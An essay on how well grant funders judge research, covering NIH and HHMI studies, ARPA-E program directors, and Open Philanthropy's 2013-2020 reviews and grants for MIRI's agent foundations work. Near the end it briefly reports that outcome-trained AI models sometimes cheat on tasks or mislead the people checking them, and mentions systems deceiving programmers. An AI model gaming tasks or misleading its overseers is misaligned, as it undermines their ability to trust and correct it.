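The Simons Foundation funded established theorists for five years without asking for a research plan, but its published accounts don't show whether this produced better science than ordinary grants would have. Economists have tested a similar arrangement in the life sciences, and other researchers have used large collections of grants and papers to measure how well reviewers and program directors choose. Unlike Project Hindsight and TRACES, which began with successes, these studies include work that came to little, or at least a comparison group, though hardly any of them are about theory.

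### Long grants to people

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American nonprofit, funds individual biologists instead of projects. An appointment usually lasts five years, and the first review is lenient. A scientist whose appointment isn't renewed gets two more years of funding while looking for other support. The standard NIH grant pays for a particular project for three to five years, and reviewers often want to see preliminary results before they approve it.

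Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still needed NIH grants. On average, the HHMI scientists had already published more than twice as many papers among the most-cited 1%. The economists therefore dropped people who had no counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners, and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled HHMI's choices. They then compared how each group's output changed.

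By this method, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's papers by 39%, papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and papers in the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also wrote 35% more flops, which Azoulay and colleagues defined as papers that ranked lower in citations than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. The economists take this as a sign that the scientists took more risks, since a funder that merely picked rising stars should not see more failures. But HHMI scientists also published more papers overall. Measured by the same method, total output rose by about a quarter and flops by about a third, so any one paper was only slightly more likely to flop.

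The two groups produced about the same amount for the first three years after the appointments. The HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, so a funder who compared the groups in year three would have concluded that the extra freedom achieved nothing. HHMI allowed for this delay in its reviews. The first review ended about 15% of appointments and depended little on how much scientists had published, while the second ended 28% and depended on it much more.

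The study's main weakness is that HHMI chose its scientists, and statistics can adjust only for recorded differences. The selection committee may have noticed who was about to try something new. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Because the long terms came with freedom, generous budgets and feedback from eminent scientists, the study can't show how long a grant should be.

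NIH reviewers gave the HHMI scientists' later applications an average score of 178, worse than the prizewinners' 162 on a scale where 100 is best. The reviewers may have disliked risky ideas, or the HHMI scientists may have put less effort into applications they didn't badly need. Reviewers had misjudged risky ideas before. In 1980 they told Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of his effort on it anyway, and four years later they wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007, but we rarely hear about scientists who ignored good advice and lost their grants.

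### What review scores predict

NIH review panels rank each application on a percentile scale, where 0 is best. Two economists examined 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's earlier papers, grants, experience and institution. A score about ten points worse went with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. The reviewers evidently learned something from the proposals about the research's prospects that the applicants' records didn't show.

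Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. When one grant is picked at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the score ranks them correctly 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

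Both results can be right, because a real difference in averages can be a poor guide to how a single grant will perform. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, a grant receives on average 9.6 fewer citations for each extra percentile point, or 96 fewer for ten points. But citations for grants with the same score have a standard deviation of about 600. If a funder compared 1,000 grants at the 5th percentile with 1,000 at the 15th, the better-scored group should lead by about 96,000 citations, more than three times the standard deviation of the difference between the group totals. With ten grants in each group, the expected lead is 960 citations, and chance alone would usually produce a larger gap. The scores are therefore useful to the NIH, which funds thousands of grants, but would give a foundation that funds ten almost no help.

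The narrower sample, from which reviewers had already removed the weak applications, is part of the explanation. It can't be the main one, because the two economists found the scores most informative near the top. Fang and his colleagues also found that grants with percentiles of 2 or better stood out. From 3 to 20, they saw no significant difference between neighboring scores, though one point is a very small difference to look for. They also did not adjust citations for the year of the grant. They acknowledge that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became more selective, which could create a correlation by itself. The economists avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year.

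Fang and colleagues calculate that if scores decided which half of these grants to fund, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of getting money. A grant in the less-cited half would then have a 42% chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (58/42). A ratio of 1.4 raises a 5% chance of success to only about 7%, while a ratio of 3 would raise it to 14%.

Both analyses cover only funded grants, so neither can show how many good applications the reviewers rejected.

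If scores can't separate good applications from slightly better ones, a funder could draw lots among them. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best 20% and that the NIH then choose among these at random or by its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for one of its programs. *Research Funding*, which argues for a modified lottery, cites two smaller NIH studies, of more than 400 and 1,492 grants, in which scores were also poor predictors. A lottery would save reviewers a lot of time, but it would lose the small average advantage of better-scored grants. The economists' results suggest that this loss would be largest among the very best applications, where scores help predict rare, outstanding papers.

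A lottery would also produce better evidence. Winners and losers would differ only by luck, so comparing them later would show the effect of the funding. But applicants would first have to get into the draw, and the referee who rejected Ralph Merkle's paper would probably have kept him out.

### Close reviewers and novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. Each of 142 researchers, some from the field of the disease in question and some from outside it, received 15 of the 150 proposals at random, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators and applicants didn't know each other's identities. Because the assignment was random, close experts could have received worse proposals only by chance.

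Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. On a ten-point scale, the closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. When the researchers ranked the proposals by the closest experts' scores instead of all evaluators' scores, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150. They think specialists notice more flaws. They found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests, since the effect was no stronger among the nearest rivals or senior evaluators.

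This complicates the Danish finding that reviewers who specialize in a proposal's topic are more reliable when they are negative. If specialists are harsher about almost everything, a funder should compare a specialist's score with the scores that person gave other proposals. Otherwise, a proposal that only specialists can follow, as is common in theoretical research, will lose to one that a generalist liked.

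The experiment's result on novelty is weaker. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by how many pairs of keywords in a proposal had not appeared together before in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored lower. The experiment could not assign novelty at random, and this analysis used only 689 evaluator-proposal pairs, all involving applicants from the university. The penalty also depended heavily on statistical adjustments for the topic, the applicant's record and the features of the proposal. Without them, it was about a tenth as large and impossible to distinguish from zero. The experiment also had no measure of the proposals' true quality, so very novel ones may have scored badly because they were worse.

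### How long novel work waits

There is better evidence that novel work sometimes succeeds and that the success comes late. In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) followed 1,056,936 papers published in 2001 in all fields. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, with more credit for journals that had little in common. Only 11% of papers qualified as novel, and the researchers called the top 1% in each field highly novel.

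Over 14 years, highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1% than comparable papers with no new combinations. In the first three years, they were less likely to be among the most cited, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers needed at least nine years to show an advantage. Much of the recognition for novel papers came from other fields, and they were not necessarily highly cited in their own. A funder who counts citations after three years, or asks only people in the applicant's field, will therefore tend to miss these papers.

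The advantage is small in absolute terms. If about 1% of ordinary papers become big hits, about 1.4% of highly novel ones do. Wang and colleagues could also study only published papers, and reference lists are a poor guide to novelty in theoretical research. The first version of Merkle's paper cited no literature, so it would not have counted as novel by this measure.

Some papers wait far longer than nine years. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured delayed recognition in more than 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line on a graph from the number of citations in its first year to the number in its best year. They then added up how far the paper fell below that line:

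B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ).

Here cₜ is the number of citations the paper received *t* years after publication, and ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year. The sum runs from publication to the best year. Dividing by cₜ means that even a few early citations lower the result considerably. For an invented paper that gets 20 citations in its best year, the formula gives:

| Citations before the best year | Best year | B |
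|---|---|---|
| Rising steadily from zero | 10 | 0 |
| None at first, then two a year | 10 | 36 |
| None | 10 | 90 |
| None | 20 | 190 |

Ke and colleagues found that most papers have low values of B and a few have enormous ones, with no gap that would separate neglected masterpieces from ordinary papers. Many of the extreme cases became influential more than 50 years after publication, and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson took more than a century. The extreme cases in physics include a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein and two colleagues, so a famous name didn't always help.

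Physics, chemistry and mathematics had higher rates of extremely delayed recognition than other fields, and the recognition often came from a different discipline. These rates are the most direct sign in any of these studies that funders of theory should expect to wait longer than funders of biology.

The extreme cases are all papers that eventually succeeded, so they don't show that a funder should be patient with every ignored theory. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports an earlier finding that a paper's chance of being noticed falls steeply the longer it is deeply neglected. The length of the wait matters less if the paper gets some citations in the meantime. Ten years with almost no citations is therefore a bad sign for a theory, and a worse one than ten years with a few citations each year.

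### Program directors who overrule reviewers

ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, copied DARPA's practice of hiring experts for a few years and letting them choose projects. It also collects outside reviews of every full proposal, but the experts, called program directors, can ignore them. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses these reviews to compare the directors' choices with the ones the reviewers would have made.

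One study covered 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which the directors selected 31%. Of the 165 projects that had finished, 55% would not have been funded if the directors had gone by reviewers' average scores. Each extra point in a proposal's highest score, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 16-percentage-point higher chance of funding, while the lowest score made no detectable difference. Among proposals with the same average score, directors also favored those that reviewers had called "creative."

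In most comparisons, the projects that reviewers would have rejected did not differ significantly from the others in how often they led to a paper, a patent application or a commercial step such as private investment. But 165 projects are too few to rule out a substantial difference. The projects that reviewers would have rejected were an estimated 5 or so percentage points less likely to produce at least one paper, and the data are compatible with anything from 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Projects that would have been rejected on their lowest score were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, so the harshest reviewer may sometimes have been right.

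Directors turned down some high-scoring proposals, and Goldstein and Kearney could not see what those would have achieved. They also measured results within about six years, though they expect the real effects on energy to take decades. Kearney was an investor with a firm that supports some companies ARPA-E funded.

The NIH data offer some independent support for discretion. About 1% of the grants had a percentile worse than 50, which would normally have ruled them out, but officials funded them anyway. These grants did better than their scores suggested. However, directors who overrule reviewers half the time probably can't choose as carefully as officials who make one exception in a hundred.

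ARPA-E also uses a form of staged funding. Its staff can abandon, shrink or expand a project, and Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, treat these choices as ways of managing risk. According to Physics Today, a manager can quickly end a project that isn't making progress. But staff often expanded projects instead. Among the 165 finished projects, the average length grew from a planned 2.2 years to 2.7, and the average award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. These averages can't show whether the extra money went to the right projects, since nobody knows what a project would have produced if staff had stopped it earlier.

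Directors could check progress against concrete targets. One ARPA-E program, for example, wanted batteries for electric cars that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram. Pure theory rarely has a target like this. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) argues that the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on young technologies.

### From biomedicine to theory

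Citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, but they don't show that the work paid off. The NIH studies in effect test whether reviewers' praise predicts attention from colleagues. They count papers from the first five years after a grant, so they would miss a theory that its author took ten years to write down. Clifford Cocks's 1973 method for encryption could have had no public citations until GCHQ disclosed it in 1997.

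The findings about reviewers probably apply best to theory. Nothing about biology explains why specialists are harsher than outsiders, or why experts who agree that several proposals are good can't say which is best. Reviewers of theory may well do worse, because they seldom have preliminary data. The HHMI result applies less easily, because biologists can use more money to hire people and run more experiments, while a theorist may mainly need a salary and time. The delay of four or five years is more likely to be too short for theory than too long.

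Success also means something different for NIH grants than for theory-first programs. The median NIH grant in the economists' sample led to papers with 116 citations, so most of these grants produced something other scientists used. A theory-first program may produce nothing useful, and a funder who supports only a few such programs can't rely on averages.

These studies would also be hard to repeat on theory. Suppose a signal has a likelihood ratio of 1.4, as the NIH scores did, and appears in 58% of successful programs and 42% of failures. With 20 programs of each kind, chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting the signal at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher would need records of about 150 successful theory-first programs and 150 failed ones.

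## Open Philanthropy's assessment of agent foundations, 2013 to 2020

Open Philanthropy left an unusually full record of how it judged one theory-first program, MIRI's. In 2016 it asked a dozen researchers to review MIRI's work, published many of the reviews, and explained why it was funding research it doubted. It gave MIRI much more money over the next four years but explained those grants in far less detail.

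### What MIRI was trying to do

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for years mainly tried to convince people that advanced AI could be dangerous. It took its present name in 2013 and turned to technical research, according to Open Philanthropy. MIRI lists its agent foundations agenda under 2014. The part that Open Philanthropy reviewed, highly reliable agent design, aimed to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, even if no computer could carry out the result. It included four problems:

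- how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself;
- how it should decide when others can predict its decision, or when copies of it face the same choice;
- how confident it should be in a mathematical claim that it has no time to prove;
- how it can trust a successor that thinks better than it does.

The existing ideal was AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. But AIXI stands outside the world it acts on, so it can't reason about itself as part of that world. In 2015 Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, set the institute the benchmark of fixing this by 2020, which he called very ambitious.

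Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, summarized MIRI's case roughly as follows. Advanced AI will have enormous effects, and after some point people may be unable to correct it. Designers who lack a sound account of reasoning and decision-making will make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic, so they need that account before building advanced AI. Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write more detailed versions of the argument, but found them less persuasive than this simple one.

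Soares mostly accepted the summary, but he expected most serious flaws to stop a system from working or to be obvious before anyone used it. He worried about early design choices that look small and are hard to reverse. His example was an early-1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He hoped theory would help designers as the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes had, though those examples are all successes.

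### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result from this period concerns mathematical claims that nobody has yet checked. Standard probability theory can't represent uncertainty about such claims. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi would sensibly give a 10% probability that it is a 7. But probability theory requires a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and an ideal reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same reasoning makes the probability zero.

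*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as market prices. Each mathematical claim has a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Every day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, the reasoner posts its prices, and traders buy and sell at them. Each trader is a computer program that has to work out its orders reasonably fast.

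A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed amount. A value or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of truth and falsehood that fits what the theorem prover has established so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit its prices.

This condition rules out many pricing mistakes. Suppose a program can't output both 0 and 1, but shares in "it outputs 0" sell for 70 cents and shares in "it outputs 1" sell for 60 cents. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.30 and will owe at most $1. If mistakes like this continued, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor must eventually stop making them, often long before anyone has run the programs.

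Suppose the price of a share in "this digit is a 7" stays at 20 cents for later and later digits of pi. A trader who sells one share on each digit pays out $1 about one time in ten, and so gains about 10 cents a share on average. If the price were 5 cents, the trader would buy instead. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless somebody finds a fast way to calculate the digits.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar argument to show that the reasoner's price for each claim eventually settles. If the price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep profiting by buying low and selling high.

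"Logical Induction" proved that logical inductors exist and that a computer can, in principle, run one. A trader's orders must change continuously as prices change, so it is possible to find prices at which a given trader has nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm combines the traders into one, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the combined trader has nothing to gain.

"Logical Induction", by Garrabrant and colleagues, lists 17 properties that people had wanted from a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. The method was designed to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit, and it turned out to have ten more. That is a good sign for the definition, much as string theorists take unexpected explanations as a good sign for their theory. But its inventors called the method "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It isn't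 efficient, it can't decide which claims are worth thinking about, and its good behavior may take an extremely long time to appear.

### The 2016 review

MIRI had sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous 18 months. One of them, logical induction, was confidential and had not yet been written up, so the outside reviewers never saw it. Only Dewey and Paul Christiano, a technical adviser, assessed it.

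Christiano and three other advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the other four papers so that two advisers read each one. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safe AI. At the end, the advisers met for a day with Dewey; Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation; and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director. Warren Weaver never arranged a comparable review of Rashevsky's biology.

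Before the reviews, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published his answers:

| Work | Subject | Predicted chance that an outside reviewer would call it good | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Software that reasons about its own proofs | 10% | Impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" | Approximate answers to hard computations | 25% | Very mixed |
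| "Inductive Coherence" | Probabilities that respect logic | 20% | Not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | Learning from results that arrive late | 8% | Easy, with problems in the proof |
| Logical induction | Prices for mathematical claims | None given | No outside review |

Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on, so the five papers weren't simply MIRI's strongest work. It passed over a game theory paper that Soares thought had at least a 40% chance of a good verdict.

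The paper on reflection, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was the exception. It addresses a problem for software that would install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Kurt Gödel showed that a logical system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so the old version can't automatically accept everything that an equally powerful successor proves. Fallenstein and Kumar built a hierarchy of systems in which each level can accept the proofs of the one below, but each extra level requires a slightly stronger assumption about infinite sets. They implemented it in HOL, an existing theorem prover.

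In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project and noted that nobody had tried it on actual self-updating software. The two advisers who read the work respected it but doubted that future AI systems would reason by proving theorems, and one found it unexciting as safety research.

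Reviewers were more critical of "Inductive Coherence". One pointed out that its algorithm runs in doubly exponential time. If that means 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, the calculation takes about 4 billion steps when *n* is 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ when *n* is 10. Soares answered that "doubly exponential" was progress because earlier ideal methods couldn't run on any computer. That answer is fair if the goal is to define good reasoning, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the algorithm.

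One reviewer of "Asymptotic Convergence" thought any competent, mathematically mature graduate student could derive its main results in "a day or two". A second reviewer thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof, and listed several problems in MIRI's proof. MIRI posted clarifications.

MIRI (2016) replied that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" had led directly to logical induction. One gives a way to respect the logical relations between claims, the other a way to learn from how often similar claims turn out true. Soares agreed that neither was compelling alone. MIRI had been interested in how the simple methods for the two tasks conflicted, which meant that a reasoner built for one couldn't easily do the other. The reviewers had mostly judged how hard each theorem was to prove, and the conflict appeared only when the two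 papers were considered together.

MIRI was right that the papers were leading to something better. Logical induction appeared within weeks and combined the two abilities. Any group with weak papers could make the same claim, so the claim needed a result like this to support it. The result doesn't show whether logical induction leads to safer AI.

### What Open Philanthropy concluded

Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work overall "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially better.

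The advisers had more basic doubts about the work's relevance. Most didn't think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making AI safe, although some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy called its judgment about relevance particularly tentative. Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser, even though the evidence on specialists suggests that they judge more harshly.

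MIRI had also warned that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If so, the poor reviews were very weak evidence against its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers are unimpressed by 90% of good theoretical programs and 98% of bad ones. If a program starts with a 10% chance of being good, an unimpressed panel lowers that chance only to about 9%. An impressed panel raises it to about 36%, because good programs are five times as likely as bad ones to impress reviewers.

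Soares's forecasts held up fairly well. The reflection paper got a good outside review, which he had given a 10% chance. But if the four papers' chances were independent, his forecasts implied about an even chance that at least one would do well. He also said he would be quite surprised by serious technical flaws, and one reviewer found some.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, expected the techniques in a safe AI to have very simple cores. He expected a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years to think, "Oh I could have thought of that." Ralph Merkle's last referee did call Merkle's idea simple. But plenty of unimportant ideas are simple too, so a funder can learn little about an idea's importance from its simplicity.

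One critic, writing on a forum for donors, thought weak research explained the reviews better than poor communication did. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and if 100 hours of Dewey's time weren't enough, the critic doubted that MIRI could ever convince the wider field. This seems to me the hardest point for MIRI to answer, but Soares had a partial reply. When Dewey wrote down what he understood halfway through the process, Soares found many misunderstandings, which he blamed on himself and which had taken up some of the 100 hours.

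### Why the grant was $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. It thought there was a case for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year, and chose one that it felt would signal its attitude accurately. The sum was similar to what it expected to give good, but not the very best, academics in the field.

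Open Philanthropy funded MIRI at all mainly because its own assessment of the research might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results, and other funders were less likely to pay for this research than for most alternatives. Open Philanthropy also hoped to bring more people and more varied ideas into the field. It noted that some of MIRI's staff had begun a second research agenda, closer to ordinary machine learning, in May 2016.

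Open Philanthropy gave part of the money for things MIRI had already done. MIRI had been writing about how to give AI the right goals since at least 2001, and the advisers agreed that this deserved some support. Its senior staff had also spent a lot of time on the review. But Open Philanthropy worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the whole subject. Because so many considerations went into the grant, the $500,000 doesn't show how much Open Philanthropy valued agent foundations.

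Open Philanthropy expected to renew the grant the next year and to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years. To continue funding MIRI beyond that, it would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case for the theory, impressive results from the machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

### Dewey's 10%

In 2017, before the renewal, Dewey published his own assessment of MIRI's research. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfactory, that advanced AI could become impossible to correct, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, but he doubted that work on agent foundations would prevent those mistakes.

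He could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that it inspired them, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. He put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI at perhaps 25%. Soares thought AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas the field already had.

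Dewey also expected a very promising theory to have won more strong supporters among AI researchers. He considered whether MIRI's unusual style had put them off, as he believed it had in philosophy, where a few philosophers who had seriously studied MIRI's decision theory thought it a significant advance and most of the profession took little notice. But he knew of no comparable group of AI researchers who had studied highly reliable agent design and admired it. Given both doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that the theory would significantly help people build safe AI if it matured and little other alignment research existed.

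Other research existed, which brought the figure down to about 10%. Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. A harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. He borrowed Christiano's argument that such a system wouldn't need to understand people perfectly. A rough idea of what they want would be enough for it to know that they would rather be asked than manipulated, and asking would correct many other errors. He also thought that if missing theory was a serious problem, some early and less dangerous system would probably fail in a way that revealed it.

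Dewey's estimate of 10% isn't low for research with so much at stake, and it is twice the share of promising biomedical technologies that reached licensed use in Ioannidis's sample. But the estimate assumes that the theory reaches maturity. If the chance of that were only 50%, the overall figure would be 5%, and any one grant would account for only part of it.

Dewey thought it would be a mistake to give MIRI's researchers only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than he was, because they were thoughtful and had been right early about the importance of AI risk. So he wanted enough of the work to continue that people would find out if it was more important than it looked. MIRI's existing size seemed about right for that, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

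Soares replied that MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many failures at once, including systems that deceive their programmers or whose goals diverge from the intended ones as the systems grow more capable. MIRI didn't choose problems by matching each one to a particular disaster. This approach makes the program more plausible as basic science but harder for a funder to check, since no single result would be strong evidence for or against it.

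### The renewal and the favorable review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was close to what Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016, and the grant came a year before the planned reassessment.

The decision came largely from one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom the field generally regarded as outstanding. It had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was similarly excited about MIRI's research. It said that it wouldn't normally make such a grant for this reason alone, and that its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical on balance. But it now had a much firmer basis for thinking that the work had some real chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made other grants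 in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

If MIRI was right that good and bad theory both usually fail to impress experts, then one excellent expert's enthusiasm was strong evidence, though how strong depends on how many people were asked. If 5% of outstanding researchers would admire a program that won't succeed, the chance of finding at least one admirer among ten of them is about 40%. Open Philanthropy hasn't said how many experts it approached or named the one who was impressed.

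A critic on a forum bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favorable than the last. He conceded and sent the money to MIRI at the winner's request.

### The grants of 2019 and 2020

| Award | Amount | Period | Main stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Doubts about its own review, and MIRI's past contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | One very positive review |
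| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | A committee's combined judgment |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | A committee's combined judgment |

The grants total about $14.6 million. The later grants were all for general support, so MIRI could spend them on any of its work. The 2019 figure includes money Open Philanthropy added that November. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives that grant's award date, and Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) gives the date of the last grant.

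Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of this money, lists only $6,243,750 for 2020. MIRI (2020) announced that the remaining $1.46 million would come from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. But Karnofsky later added a note to *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* (2019) saying that Open Philanthropy had dropped the partnership after legal charges against Delo and never received his money. Open Philanthropy's main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid the whole amount.

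The 2020 award and the rest of the 2019 grant together gave MIRI $4.38 million a year. MIRI expected this to cover about 60% of its budget, so it relied mainly on Open Philanthropy to operate at that size.

The public explanation had meanwhile shrunk to a few sentences. Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that its committee for effective altruism support had set the amount by combining its members' judgments. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time.) In its 2019 and 2020 announcements, Open Philanthropy didn't report a new technical review or say whether MIRI had met the conditions from 2016. The committee may have had good reasons, but an outsider can't learn from them. Rockefeller's support for Rashevsky lasted about as long as people's doubts about him, and it never grew as Open Philanthropy's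 support for MIRI did.

### How the forecasts look in December 2026

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advisers, 2016: little use if deep learning leads to transformative AI within 20 years | Deep learning dominates and the theory has no known practical use, but the 20 years run to 2036 |
| Soares's benchmark: a version of AIXI that is part of its own world, by 2020 | Not met |
| Dewey, 2017: training on human examples and feedback will suit early advanced AI | Correct, though it hasn't made such systems reliably safe |
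| Dewey, 2017: a 10% chance that the mature theory would significantly help | Untested, because the theory hasn't matured |
| MIRI: without such theory, advanced AI will probably be catastrophic | Undecided |

The advisers were right about the direction of AI. The leading systems are all neural networks, trained on enormous amounts of human writing and then partly on human feedback. They finish software tasks that would take a skilled person many hours. They also make useful guesses about mathematical statements they haven't proved, and their developers didn't need a theory of logical uncertainty to make this possible.

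None of the five reviewed works seems to have helped anyone build or check such a system. Kumar's attempt to extend the reflection work was already going slowly in 2016 because HOL itself needed more development. Logical induction has done best, but its users are other theorists, some of whom have adapted its market idea from beliefs to decisions. This counts as use by other researchers, though of the weaker kind, in which they use the work to develop more theory.

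Dewey's alternative has become ordinary practice in a modified form. His argument for safety depended on people approving each step of an AI's reasoning. Developers now also reward models for reaching correct answers, largely regardless of the steps, because this makes the models much more capable. Models trained this way sometimes cheat on their tasks or mislead the people checking them. Dewey expected that if deeper theory was needed, early failures would show it. Such failures have occurred, but most developers have responded with more training and monitoring, and researchers disagree about whether better theory would have prevented the failures.

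Even a clear failure of the theory would have been weak evidence about who judged better in 2017. Dewey put the chance that a mature theory would help at 10%. If an optimist had put it at 50%, a mature theory that helped nobody would have been 1.8 times as likely on Dewey's view as on the optimist's, and this would have been a single case. The actual outcome is weaker evidence still. MIRI has since closed its agent foundations team with the main problems unsolved, and its central claim is about AI that people can no longer correct, so it cannot be tested safely on systems they can still correct.

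## Who funds alignment theory now, and on what grounds, 2020 to 2026

Most of Open Philanthropy's money for MIRI was general support, so MIRI's leaders decided which theorists to fund. They had worked on the problems for years and could read everything their staff wrote, so they knew more than any outside reviewer. They gave up on one research program in 2020 and another in 2024, for different reasons.

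### What MIRI stopped in 2020

From 2017, MIRI's largest effort was a new line of research, separate from agent foundations. The researchers looked for practical ways to build AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. MIRI kept most of this work private. Much of Open Philanthropy's funding therefore probably paid for research that its 2016 review had not covered and that the public could not read.

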